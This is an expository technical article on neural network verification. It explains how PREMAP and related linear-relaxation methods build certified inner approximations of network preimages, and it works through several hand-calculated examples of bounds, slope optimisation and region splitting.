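# Inner approximations of neural network preimages by volume-guided refinement

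## Preimages and what an inner approximation of one tells us

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that a function maps into it. For a neural network that steers a car, the preimage of the command "left" consists of every situation in which the network gives that command. Researchers in neural network verification, the field that proves statements about the behaviour of trained networks, compute preimages to find the inputs for which a network behaves as required. The exact preimage is usually too complicated to write down, so many recent methods build an inner approximation, a simpler set that lies inside the preimage, so that every point in it provably has the required output. These methods build the set from polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides). They start with a rough approximation and enlarge it by cutting the input space into smaller pieces, using volume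 estimates from random samples to decide where to cut next.

### From a yes or no to a set

Ordinary verification starts from a box C of inputs, in which each coordinate has a fixed range, and a set O of acceptable outputs. It checks whether the network f satisfies f(x) ∈ O for every x in C. For an image classifier, C might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

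A yes means the property holds for every input in the box. A no comes with a single counterexample, which doesn't show how much of the box violates the property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) object in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that such answers cannot rank two networks that both fail somewhere, even if one fails much more often. In their toy example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output a negative number. The input (1, 0) yields −5, so the answer is no. A count over a grid with steps of 0.01 finds violations at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

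Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, ran both kinds of analysis on a controller for Cartpole, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. For one range of the pole's angular velocity, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN reported that not every input in the box produces the required action. Their preimage method, also named PREMAP, returned two polytopes on which the controller provably gives that action. Based on sampling, the polytopes contain an estimated 94.9% of the inputs in the box that produce it.

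The object behind the second kind of answer is the restricted preimage:

f_C⁻¹(O) = { x ∈ C : f(x) ∈ O }

Here C is an axis-aligned box and O is a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. For example, "class 1 gets the highest score" means y₁ − yᵢ ≥ 0 for every other class i. Without the restriction to C, the preimage is in general a union of unbounded polyhedra, as *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) notes, and the share of inputs that the network maps into O is then not well defined. From here on, "preimage" means the preimage restricted to C.

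Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a parking task. Four parking lots occupy the four quadrants of the square [0, 2]², and a small network with two hidden layers of ten neurons gives each point of the square a score for each lot. The preimage of "lot 1 scores highest" is the region that the network assigns to lot 1, roughly the square [0, 1]². If a verifier is asked whether the network assigns the whole square to lot 1, it can only return "no", which is already obvious from the layout. The preimage is more informative because it shows which part of the square the network does assign to lot 1.

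An inner approximation (also called an under-approximation) is any set contained in the preimage. In the parking example, it is a polygon drawn inside the region for lot 1. It may leave out some inputs in the preimage, but it never includes one from outside. An outer approximation, or over-approximation, is a set that contains the whole preimage and perhaps other points, so its polygon is drawn around the region.

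PREMAP represents each approximation as a disjoint union of polytopes, meaning that no two of them share a point. This lets us test whether an input belongs to the set by checking a few linear inequalities, and compute the set's volume by adding up the volumes of the polytopes.

### Why the preimage is a union of polytopes

The networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, and then each neuron applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to its value z. A neuron is active if z ≥ 0 and outputs z, or inactive if z < 0 and outputs zero. The activation pattern of an input records which neurons in the network are active and which are inactive.

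For a fixed activation pattern, every layer is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and so is the whole network. The inequalities that define O therefore become linear inequalities on the input x. The conditions that make each neuron active or inactive are also linear inequalities on x, as are the bounds of the box. The inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a single polytope, or the empty set if the inequalities contradict one another. Since there are finitely many patterns, the preimage is a finite union of polytopes, with at most one for each pattern.

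Many neurons don't increase the number of activation patterns, because their input keeps the same sign throughout the box. Only the unstable neurons, whose input may be negative or positive within the box, can increase it, and k unstable neurons allow at most 2ᵏ patterns.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and computes

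- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂),
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄.

The required output is y₁ ≥ y₂, which becomes 3z₃ + z₄ ≥ 0 after substitution. If z₃ and z₄ are both active, the condition is 2z₁ + 11z₂ ≥ 0, together with the two inequalities that make them active, z₁ + 3z₂ ≥ 0 and −z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 0. The other three combinations of active and inactive states give three more polytopes in the plane of z₁ and z₂. Each of the four polytopes splits into four at the first layer, giving 16 at the input. Together these cover the whole box, so the network meets the requirement for every input in the box.

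However, only five of the 16 patterns occur on a region with nonzero area. Neither z₁ nor z₂ can be negative, so z₁ + 3z₂ cannot be either, and the neuron z₃ is always active. The other exclusions follow from working through the remaining signs.

### The exact method and its limits

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) proposed this exact backward calculation for networks that advise pilots how to turn. The method starts with the output polyhedron and pulls it back one layer at a time. For a linear layer x ↦ Wx + a, the set of all z with b − Az ≥ 0 becomes, by substitution, the set of all x with (b − Aa) − AWx ≥ 0. For a layer of n ReLU neurons, the method divides the space into 2ⁿ parts according to the signs of the coordinates and substitutes in each part separately. Because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages,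 the method can then carry each resulting polytope back through the preceding layer.

Matoba and Fleuret wanted exact preimages to avoid a source of error in an earlier analysis of the same kind of system. That analysis divided the space of aircraft positions and angles into cells, and any cell that straddled the border between two advisories had to be counted under both. Matoba and Fleuret found that with 40 divisions per dimension, 5.1% of the cells had corners with different advisories. With 200 divisions, 1.0% still did. Such errors accumulate when the analysis follows an encounter through time.

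The exact method may have to handle a huge number of patterns. The parking network has 20 hidden neurons, so it has at most 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million. Very few of them matter. When Zhang and colleagues ran the exact method on this network, the preimage for lot 1 consisted of 10 polytopes, but the computation took most of an hour. A network with six layers of 100 neurons, tiny by image-recognition standards, has up to 2⁶⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 181 digits. Matoba and Fleuret stress that real networks do not realise all their patterns, which helps in practice, but nobody can count on it for a given large network.

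A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the obstacle completely. The yes-or-no question is already NP-complete, so a method that answered it quickly in all cases would also solve many famous problems that have no known fast method. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P itself. Their proof uses an older translation of logical formulas into networks, in which each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting the violating inputs therefore also counts the formula's solutions, and most computer scientists believe there is no fast general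 method for doing that.

The theorem concerns inputs on a finite grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) also gives #P-hardness as the reason to approximate when the task is to list all the regions where a property holds. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) still start from the same hardness in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. Because these are worst-case results, an exact answer can still be possible for a particular small network, as the parking example shows, but they explain why work on larger networks has turned to approximation.

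### Approximation by interpolation

Approximate preimages are slightly older than the exact method. In 2019, Dathathri, Gao and Murray computed them in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* with a tool from logic called the Craig interpolant. Given two formulas A and B that cannot both be true, an interpolant is a third formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share. Geometrically, it describes a region that contains all of A and none of B. Dathathri and colleagues let A describe the inputs to a layer that lead to the required output, and let B be a set of sampled points that lead elsewhere. The interpolant is then an outer approximation with a simple description, and the algorithm repeats this step layer by layer back to the network's input. Because each interpolant follows from A, the region contains the whole preimage whichever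 points are sampled. The samples only help to tighten it.

Their Cartpole controller has only two actions, so they got inner approximations without extra computation. Any state outside an outer approximation of the preimage of "left" must lead to "right", so the complement of that approximation is an inner approximation of the preimage of "right". Each outer approximation was a union of two half-spaces, and each inner approximation was a single polytope.

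Inner and outer approximations of a preimage can help determine whether a point is robust, meaning that the network gives the same label to its whole neighbourhood. The point is robust if the neighbourhood lies within the inner approximation, and not robust if any of it lies outside the outer one. If the neighbourhood extends into the gap between the two but no further, the approximations can't determine whether the point is robust. This happened for one of the 50 points tested on a two-dimensional toy classifier.

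The method did not scale because its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, though almost linearly with the number of layers. These growth rates were measured on toy networks with 5 to 20 neurons per layer. PREMAP uses linear relaxation instead of interpolants, replacing each unstable neuron with linear bounds.

### Two ratios

There are two natural ways to express how large an inner approximation T is, and they are easy to confuse. The coverage ratio compares it with the true preimage:

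coverage ratio = vol(T) / vol(f_C⁻¹(O))

The certified proportion compares it with the whole box:

certified proportion = vol(T) / vol(C)

The certified proportion of the box equals the share of the preimage that the approximation covers, multiplied by the share of the box that the preimage fills. For example, if the approximation covers 90% of the preimage and the preimage fills 50% of the box, the certified proportion is 45%.

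The coverage ratio measures how well the algorithm approximated the preimage. The certified proportion also depends on the network and the choice of box. In the parking task, for example, the preimage for lot 1 fills about a quarter of the box [0, 2]², so 90% coverage certifies only about 22% of the box. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), the first version of PREMAP, used the box [0, 1]² for the same task. The preimage fills nearly all of that box, so the same coverage would certify close to 90% of it. The 94.9% for the Cartpole controller is also a coverage ratio, so an engineer cannot tell from it alone what share of the box is safe.

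The denominators also differ in how hard they are to compute. The volume of a box is just the product of its side lengths, but the hardness results show that the volume of the preimage is intractable to compute exactly, so in practice a coverage ratio has to be estimated from samples.

To guarantee that at least a certain share of the inputs is good, we need an inner approximation. Its volume cannot exceed the preimage's, so the proportion it certifies is a lower bound on the true share. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents the INVPROP algorithm, which computes outer approximations. These bound the share from above, so if one fills 60% of the box, the true share may be anything from 0 to 60%. The whole box is an outer approximation of every preimage, including an empty one. An outer approximation of the bad inputs does give a lower bound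 on the good ones, but only because its complement within the box is an inner approximation, as with the two Cartpole actions. Bounds on the outputs, which most verifiers compute, do not help here because they don't show how much of the box leads to which output.

Zhang and colleagues formalize the guarantee as a quantitative property (I, O, p), which a network satisfies if the preimage of O fills at least a fraction p of the input region I. With p = 1 this is the ordinary verification question, apart from exceptions of zero volume. In the numerical example above, where the true share is 50% and the certified proportion 45%, the inner approximation proves the property for every p up to 0.45. The property also holds for p = 0.48, but proving it would take a larger inner approximation. For p = 0.6 the property is false. An inner approximation can show this only if the algorithm has refined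 it until it coincides with the preimage, whereas an outer approximation can show it by filling less than 60% of the box.

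## Building one inner polytope and enlarging it

PREMAP begins with one polytope for the whole box and cuts the box into pieces later. It finds this polytope by bounding the network from below with linear functions. The points where such a function is at least zero form a half-space, and the network's value is also at least zero there. The first polytope is often small and can be empty, but the bounds contain free parameters that PREMAP adjusts to enlarge it.

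### One function for each output requirement

The output set O consists of K linear inequalities on the network's output y, which we can write as cᵢᵀy + dᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K. For each inequality, Zhang and colleagues append a linear layer with a single output to the network, so that the extended network computes

gᵢ(x) = cᵢᵀf(x) + dᵢ

An input in the box C belongs to the preimage exactly when all K functions are at least zero at that input. For lot 1 in the parking task, the three functions are y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₃ and y₁ − y₄. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such functions. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster successor that uses the same construction but writes the K functions as one layer with K outputs.

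Bounding y₁ − y₂ from below directly usually gives a stronger result than bounding y₁ from below, bounding y₂ from above and subtracting. Both scores depend on the same neurons, and with separate bounds, errors that would cancel in the difference add up instead. For example, if y₁ and y₂ both equal the output of the same unstable neuron, their difference is zero, but the neuron's lower and upper bounds differ, so subtracting them does not give zero. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) therefore recommends bounding the difference directly. It introduced CROWN, the bounding method on which PREMAP builds.

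### Two lines around each ReLU

Write v for the input of a neuron, and suppose that v stays between l and u for every x in the box. Only an unstable neuron, for which l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Linear relaxation encloses its output between two lines:

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It is the tightest linear upper bound, since any line at or above the graph at both ends is also at or above the chord in between. The chord is furthest from the ReLU at v = 0, where the error is −ul/(u − l). A narrower range can make this error much smaller. It is 1 when the range is −2 to 2, but 0.1 when the range is −0.2 to 0.2.

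The lower line αv is valid for every slope α from 0 to 1, because αv ≤ v when v is positive and αv ≤ 0 when v is negative. No slope is best for all inputs. With α = 0 the line is exact for negative inputs but too low by v for a positive input v, while with α = 1 it is exact for positive inputs and too low for negative ones.

CROWN uses a fixed rule that sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The area is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2, which is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the lower line parallel to the chord. Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared the two methods on a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Both methods compute a distance within which no change to the image can produce a chosen wrong label, and CROWN's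 distance was on average 26% larger.

Similar pairs of lines exist for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, so the construction also works for networks without ReLUs, although their preimages are not unions of polytopes.

### Carrying the bound back to the inputs

The next step combines the lines for all neurons into one linear lower bound on gᵢ. It starts at the output, where gᵢ is a linear function of the outputs of the last hidden layer. If a neuron's coefficient in that function is positive, the method replaces the neuron with its lower line. If the coefficient is negative, the method uses the chord, because multiplying an upper bound by a negative number gives a lower bound.

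The result is a linear function of the inputs to the last hidden layer. These inputs are themselves linear in the outputs of the layer before, so the method can substitute and repeat the replacement there. Once it has passed the first layer, it has a linear function of the network's input:

g̲ᵢ(x) = aᵢᵀx + bᵢ ≤ gᵢ(x) for every x in C

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the name linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) for methods that bound networks with linear functions in this way.

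The lines require a range for every neuron. For the first hidden layer, the ranges follow directly from the box. For a deeper neuron, the method treats the neuron as the output of a smaller network and runs the same backward pass to get lower and upper linear functions. The smallest value of a linear function on a box is easy to find because each input is at one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

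The whole calculation takes time proportional to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons, so it avoids the exponential growth of the exact method. In 2018, CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

We calculated the following example for this text, using the four-neuron network from the previous section. The requirement was g = 3z₃ + z₄ ≥ 0 on the box [−1, 1]². The inputs to the first two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. We call their lower slopes α₁ and α₂.

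The input to the third neuron is z₁ + 3z₂. Both coefficients are positive, so its lower bound is α₁(x₁ + x₂) + 3α₂(x₁ − x₂). With both slopes at 0, the bound is 0, which proves that the neuron is always active. With both slopes at 1, the bound is 4x₁ − 2x₂, which falls to −6 at the corner (−1, 1), so the method would wrongly treat the neuron as unstable. The fourth neuron is unstable, because its input, −z₁ + 2z₂, ranges from −2 to 4.

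For the backward pass, suppose the method has recognised the third neuron as active and replaces z₃ with z₁ + 3z₂. The coefficient of z₄ is positive, so the lower line applies, and with a slope of 1 it is −z₁ + 2z₂. Together this gives

g ≥ 3(z₁ + 3z₂) + (−z₁ + 2z₂) = 2z₁ + 11z₂

The coefficients are positive again, so the final bound is 2α₁(x₁ + x₂) + 11α₂(x₁ − x₂). If both slopes are 1, the condition becomes 13x₁ − 9x₂ ≥ 0. The line where this is zero passes through the centre of the box, so the polytope is half the box. If both slopes are 0, the condition is 0 ≥ 0, which always holds, so the polytope is the whole box. The whole box is the true preimage, which the exact method built from up to 16 polytopes.

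The third neuron also shows that the slopes in early layers affect the ranges of later neurons, and that narrower ranges bring the later chords closer to the ReLU. Xu and colleagues exploit this effect. Many older verifiers fixed all the ranges first and then computed the output bound with a linear programming solver, which finds the optimum of a linear function under linear constraints. With the ranges fixed, the best slopes can match the solver's bound but not beat it. If the slopes can also change the ranges, the bound can be tighter than the solver's, as Xu and colleagues observed in practice.

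### Why the polytope lies inside the preimage

The polytope consists of the points in the box where all K linear bounds are at least zero:

T = { x ∈ C : g̲₁(x) ≥ 0, …, g̲_K(x) ≥ 0 }

T is an inner approximation of the preimage. Any x in T lies in C, so gᵢ(x) ≥ g̲ᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i. Hence f(x) satisfies all K inequalities that define O, and x is in the preimage.

The same calculation with upper bounds on the gᵢ gives an outer approximation, because every point of the preimage also satisfies the constraints formed from those bounds.

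For the parking network on the box [0, 1]², Zhang and colleagues obtained these three conditions:

- −3.79x₁ + x₂ + 2.65 ≥ 0
- 0.34x₁ − x₂ + 0.60 ≥ 0
- −1.11x₁ − x₂ + 1.99 ≥ 0

The first version of their paper gives the constant in the second condition as −0.60, which would make the polytope empty. The line plotted in the journal version, *A Unifying PREiMage APproximation Framework for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), corresponds to +0.60. With that value, the polytope has an area of about 0.60. The true preimage nearly fills the box, whose area is 1, so this single polytope covers roughly three fifths of the preimage. The first condition cuts off a strip on the right, the second cuts off a wedge at the top, and the third has no further effect.

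### A worked example with two neurons

A network with only two neurons shows where the rest of the preimage gets lost. This example is also a calculation made for this text. On the box [−1, 1]², let

g(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and let the requirement be g(x) ≥ 0. Both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so the chord for an input v is v/2 + 1. Both have a negative coefficient in g, so the lower bound on g uses the two chords:

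g(x) ≥ 1.5 − ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = −0.5 − x₁

The right-hand side is at least zero when x₁ ≤ −0.5. The polytope is therefore the left quarter of the box, a rectangle with area 1.

To find the area of the true preimage, we can subtract the part of the box where g is negative. There are three such pieces:

- Where both neurons are active, g = 1.5 − 2x₁, which is negative for x₁ > 0.75. This piece is a trapezoid with area 0.4375.
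- Where only the first neuron is active, g is negative for x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. This piece is a small triangle near the corner (1, 1) with area 0.0625.
- Where only the second neuron is active, there is a mirror image of that triangle near the corner (1, −1), also with area 0.0625.

The box has area 4, so the preimage has area 4 − 0.5625 = 3.4375. The coverage ratio is 1/3.4375, or 29.1%, and the certified proportion is 1/4, or 25%.

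Most of the loss comes from the middle of the box. At the origin, g is 1.5, well above zero. But both chords have their largest error there, 1 each, so the linear bound is −0.5 and the polytope excludes the origin.

The example also shows why the definition of T includes the box. The point (−1, 4) satisfies x₁ ≤ −0.5, but g is −1.5 there. The bound doesn't apply at this point because it lies outside the box, where the first neuron's input can exceed 2, beyond which the chord is no longer above the ReLU.

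Better slopes cannot enlarge this polytope because the calculation doesn't use the lower lines, and the chords have no free parameter. The only remedy is to split the box so that the neurons have narrower ranges in each part. Zhang and colleagues expect to need such splits in general, since a single polytope is unlikely to approximate the preimage well even with improved slopes.

### Slopes for the worst case and slopes for volume

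When a neuron's coefficient is positive, the lower slope matters, and the best choice depends on what the bound is for. A robustness verifier tries to prove that g is at least zero on the whole box. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the slopes that maximize the minimum of the linear bound over the box. If this minimum is at least zero, the property holds for every input in the box.

The quality of an inner approximation depends on how much of the box has a lower bound of at least zero, not on the bound's minimum. If the property fails somewhere in the box, every valid lower bound has a negative minimum, and raising that minimum may not add any points to the polytope.

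Another calculation made for this text shows that the two aims can lead to opposite choices even with one neuron and one input. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.1 on the interval [−1, 1.5]. The true preimage of g ≥ 0 is [0.1, 1.5], which has length 1.4. The linear bound is αx − 0.1, and its minimum on the interval is −α − 0.1, at x = −1. The inner approximation is the set of points where αx ≥ 0.1.

| Slope α | Minimum of the bound | Inner approximation | Length |
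|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | empty | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | [0.5, 1.5] | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | [0.2, 1.5] | 1.3 |
| 1 | −1.1 | [0.1, 1.5] | 1.4 |

Maximising the minimum selects α = 0. This is a perfect result for a verifier, since −0.1 is the true minimum of g, but it makes the inner approximation empty. Maximising the length selects α = 1, which gives the exact preimage.

CROWN's fixed rule would also select α = 1 here, because 1.5 is greater than |−1|. But the rule depends only on the neuron's range, not on the output requirement. If we change the function to ReLU(x) + 0.5, the requirement holds on the whole interval, and any slope up to 0.5 proves it. The rule still selects α = 1, which gives only [−0.5, 1.5]. For this reason, PREMAP searches for slopes that make the volume large instead of using a fixed rule.

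The search has many variables because each of the K functions has its own slopes. The parking network has 20 hidden neurons and three output conditions, so the final backward passes involve up to 60 slopes.

### A volume that gradients can follow

Computing the exact volume of a polytope is expensive, and Zhang and colleagues note that the available tools don't make it easy to optimise the volume with respect to the slopes. PREMAP therefore uses a Monte Carlo estimate. It draws N points x₁, …, x_N uniformly from the box and counts how many fall in the polytope:

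estimated volume = (vol(C)/N) × (number of points xⱼ with minᵢ g̲ᵢ(xⱼ) ≥ 0)

The minimum appears because a point is in the polytope only if its smallest bound is at least zero.

This estimate is still unsuitable for gradient methods, which improve the slopes by changing them in the direction that increases a quantity. A tiny change in a slope usually doesn't move the polytope's border past any sample point, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. The worst case is an empty polytope, because the count is then also zero for all similar slopes and can't be used to choose a direction.

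Zhang and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 count with a smooth score, the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) applied to each point's smallest bound. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at t = 0. A point just outside the polytope therefore scores a little under 0.5, and its score increases as the border moves towards it.

The minimum needs smoothing as well. It depends only on the smallest of the K bounds, and its gradient jumps when a different bound becomes the smallest. The replacement is based on the log-sum-exp function, LSE(t₁, …, t_K) = log(eᵗ¹ + … + eᵗᴷ), which is a smooth approximation of the maximum. Changing the signs before and after turns it into an approximation of the minimum:

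min(t₁, …, t_K) ≈ −LSE(−t₁, …, −t_K)

The approximation is never above the true minimum and never more than log K below it. When we put it into the sigmoid, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the score of a sample point becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−g̲₁(xⱼ)) + … + e^(−g̲_K(xⱼ)))

If all K bounds are large and positive, the exponentials are tiny and the score is close to 1. One clearly negative bound brings the score close to 0. With three conditions, a point where all three bounds are zero scores 1/4.

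The smoothed volume is the average score times the volume of the box. PREMAP increases it with projected gradient steps. Each step computes the gradient with respect to all the slopes, moves them a small distance in that direction, and then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. On the parking network, these steps shift the borders set by all three conditions and enlarge the polytope.

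In the example g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.1 on [−1, 1.5], the smoothed length increases steadily with α, so the search correctly ends at α = 1. But its values are poor estimates of the true length. Even with enough samples to make random error negligible, the smoothed length is 1.19 at α = 0, where the true length is 0, and 1.33 at α = 1, where the true length is 1.4.

The smoothing can also lead to a bad choice. For the same function on the mirrored interval [−1.5, 1], a slope of 1 again gives the exact preimage, now [0.1, 1]. But the same kind of calculation gives a smoothed length of 1.19 at α = 0 and 1.06 at α = 1, so the search ends at α = 0 with an empty set. This happens because the negative part of the interval is longer than the positive part, and under a slope of 0 each of its points counts as a near miss and scores almost 0.5.

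Multiplying g by 10 doesn't change the preimage, but it makes the sigmoid steeper relative to the bounds. The smoothed length is then 0.67 at α = 0 and 0.90 at α = 1, so the better slope has the higher score. But a search that starts at α = 0 would stay there, because the score drops at first as α increases. The result can therefore depend on the scale of the output condition and on the starting slopes.

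### Why sampling cannot make the polytope wrong

A bad choice of slopes makes the polytope smaller than necessary, but never incorrect. The sample points influence only the values of α, and every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. Each gradient step has to bring the slopes back into that interval because with α = 1.2, for example, the line would be above the ReLU for positive inputs, and the proof would fail.

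The ranges of the neurons depend on the slopes too, but they remain correct for the same reason. The ranges in the first layer come directly from the box, and valid ranges and slopes in one layer give valid ranges in the next, up to the output. The proof that T lies inside the preimage therefore holds whichever points PREMAP draws, even if they are few or all fall in one corner of the box. Random error does affect any volume that PREMAP estimates from samples.

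The number of samples still affects the size of the polytope. Björklund and colleagues warn that with too few points, the search may overfit and find slopes that suit those points but not the whole region. PREMAP2 therefore draws more points whenever splitting leaves a region with too few. By default it uses 2,000 points per region, and it starts with five times as many for the whole box, where they are easy to draw.

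PREMAP2 also lets the user give some inputs more weight than others, for example to concentrate on dangerous driving conditions. The search then uses a weighted average of the scores, so it favours slopes that cover the more heavily weighted inputs. The weights don't affect the proof, since they too only influence which valid slopes the search selects.

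## Choosing the region to refine and the input to split

To improve on a single polytope, PREMAP splits the box into regions and builds a separate polytope in each. Halving the box along all d inputs would produce 2ᵈ regions, so PREMAP makes one split at a time, first choosing which region to split and along which input.

### The refinement loop

The user supplies the network, the box C, the output set O, a target volume v and a maximum number of iterations R. PREMAP keeps its regions in a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the entry with the highest priority. Each entry consists of a region, its polytope and its priority, which is an estimate of how much of the preimage in that region the polytope misses. The algorithm runs as follows:

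1. Build a polytope for the whole box and put the box in the queue.
2. Estimate the total volume of the polytopes in the queue. Stop if it has reached v or if R iterations have passed.
3. Remove the region with the highest priority.
4. Choose an input and cut the region in half at the midpoint of that input's range.
5. Build a new polytope for each half, with its own neuron ranges and its own search for good slopes.
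6. Compute the priorities of the two halves, put both in the queue and return to step 2.

Step 4 can also cut along a hidden neuron, but the user has to choose one kind of cut for the whole run.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set v to a target coverage ratio times the estimated volume of the preimage. The target was 90% for the parking task and 75% for larger controllers such as Cartpole, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. To check a quantitative property with proportion p, they set v to p times the volume of the box.

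Each iteration replaces one region with two, so after s cuts there are s + 1 regions, which together fill the box. They overlap only on their borders, which have no volume. The polytope in each region satisfies the K linear bounds computed for that region and the region's limits. In the parking task, for example, a cut at x₂ = 0.5 adds x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0 to one polytope and −x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 to the other.

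The loop is an anytime algorithm, meaning it can stop after any iteration, even before the first cut, and still return a valid inner approximation. Every polytope lies inside the preimage, so their union does too. Further iterations usually enlarge the union, but a single cut may not, because of the search for slopes.

PREMAP2 uses this freedom to save time. If no sample point in a new half has the required output, it can skip the slow bound calculation and leave that half without a polytope. The samples may have missed a thin piece of the preimage, which then stays uncovered, but the approximation remains correct.

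### The region with the largest gap

The priority of a region C′ is the difference between two sampled volumes. PREMAP draws N points uniformly from C′ and computes

priority(C′) = (vol(C′)/N) × (number of points in the preimage − number of points in the polytope)

PREMAP checks whether a point is in the preimage by running the network on it. The polytope lies inside the preimage, so when both counts use the same points, their difference is the number of points in the preimage but outside the polytope. Multiplying this number by vol(C′)/N gives an estimate of the volume of the preimage that the polytope doesn't cover.

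The gap is the most that further cuts in a region could add to the approximation. It is zero if the polytope already covers all of the preimage in the region or if the region contains none of the preimage. PREMAP does not cut either kind of region further while a larger gap remains elsewhere. Verifiers use a similar loop, called branch and bound, but they use it to improve the bound on the network's worst output, so they may cut a small region with one very bad input before a large region with many uncovered inputs.

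The priority doesn't account for how hard the missing volume is to cover. One region may need a single cut, while another with an equally large gap may need a hundred.

The estimate becomes less reliable when few samples remain in a region. The published algorithm draws N points for each new region, but according to Björklund and colleagues, the original PREMAP draws one large set at the start and divides it at every cut. Of 10,000 points, only about ten would remain in a region after ten halvings. If none of the ten falls in the part of the preimage that the polytope misses, the priority is zero and the region goes to the back of the queue. PREMAP2 prevents this by drawing new points.

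Zhang and colleagues tested different sample sizes on Cartpole for the first version of PREMAP and chose 10,000 points. The number of polytopes needed to reach the target fell as the sample grew but levelled off at about that size, and larger samples mainly added running time.

### Longest edge or largest volume

The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest range, which is the longest edge of the region. This requires no bound calculations, but as *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out, it ignores how the network depends on each input. The rule splits the input with the widest range even if that input has no effect on the output. The choice also depends on units. In VCAS, a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, the range of relative altitudes is 80 times as wide as the range of climb rates, so the rule would split only altitude for a long time unless the inputs were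 rescaled.

The first version of PREMAP uses a greedy rule instead. For each input, it tries splitting the region along that input, builds polytopes for both halves and estimates their total volume. It keeps the split with the largest total.

The two-neuron example from the previous section shows how this works. The function was

g(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the box [−1, 1]². The single polytope had area 1, while the preimage of g ≥ 0 has area 3.4375.

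Suppose PREMAP cuts x₁ at 0. In the left half, the inputs to both neurons range from −2 to 1 instead of −2 to 2. The chord for an input v is now (v + 2)/3, and the lower bound on g becomes

1.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/3 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3 = 1/6 − 2x₁/3

This is positive for every x₁ ≤ 0, so the polytope is the whole left half, with area 2. In the right half, the neuron inputs range from −1 to 2 and the bound is 1/6 − 4x₁/3, which is at least zero only for x₁ ≤ 0.125. This gives a strip with area 0.25, so the total area is 2.25.

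If PREMAP cuts x₂ at 0 instead, one neuron's input in each half ranges from −2 to 1 and the other's from −1 to 2. In the lower half the bound is 1/6 − x₁ + x₂/3, and the polytope has area 1. The upper half is its mirror image, so the total area is 2. PREMAP therefore cuts x₁ under the greedy rule.

The left half now has no gap. In the right half, the preimage has volume 1.4375 and the polytope covers 0.25, leaving a gap of 1.1875, so the method refines that half next.

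Cutting the right half at x₁ = 0.5 gives a polytope with area 0.5 on the left and an empty one on the right. Cutting at x₂ = 0 works better because it stabilises one neuron in each part. In the upper part, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative and the first neuron is always active. Only the second neuron still needs a chord, and the bound becomes 1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The polytope has area 0.5, and so does its mirror image in the lower part.

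| Cut | Candidate | Total area | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x₁ at 0 | 2.25 | 65.5% |
| First | x₂ at 0 | 2.0 | 58.2% |
| Second, in the right half | x₁ at 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.7% |
| Second, in the right half | x₂ at 0 | 3.0 | 87.3% |

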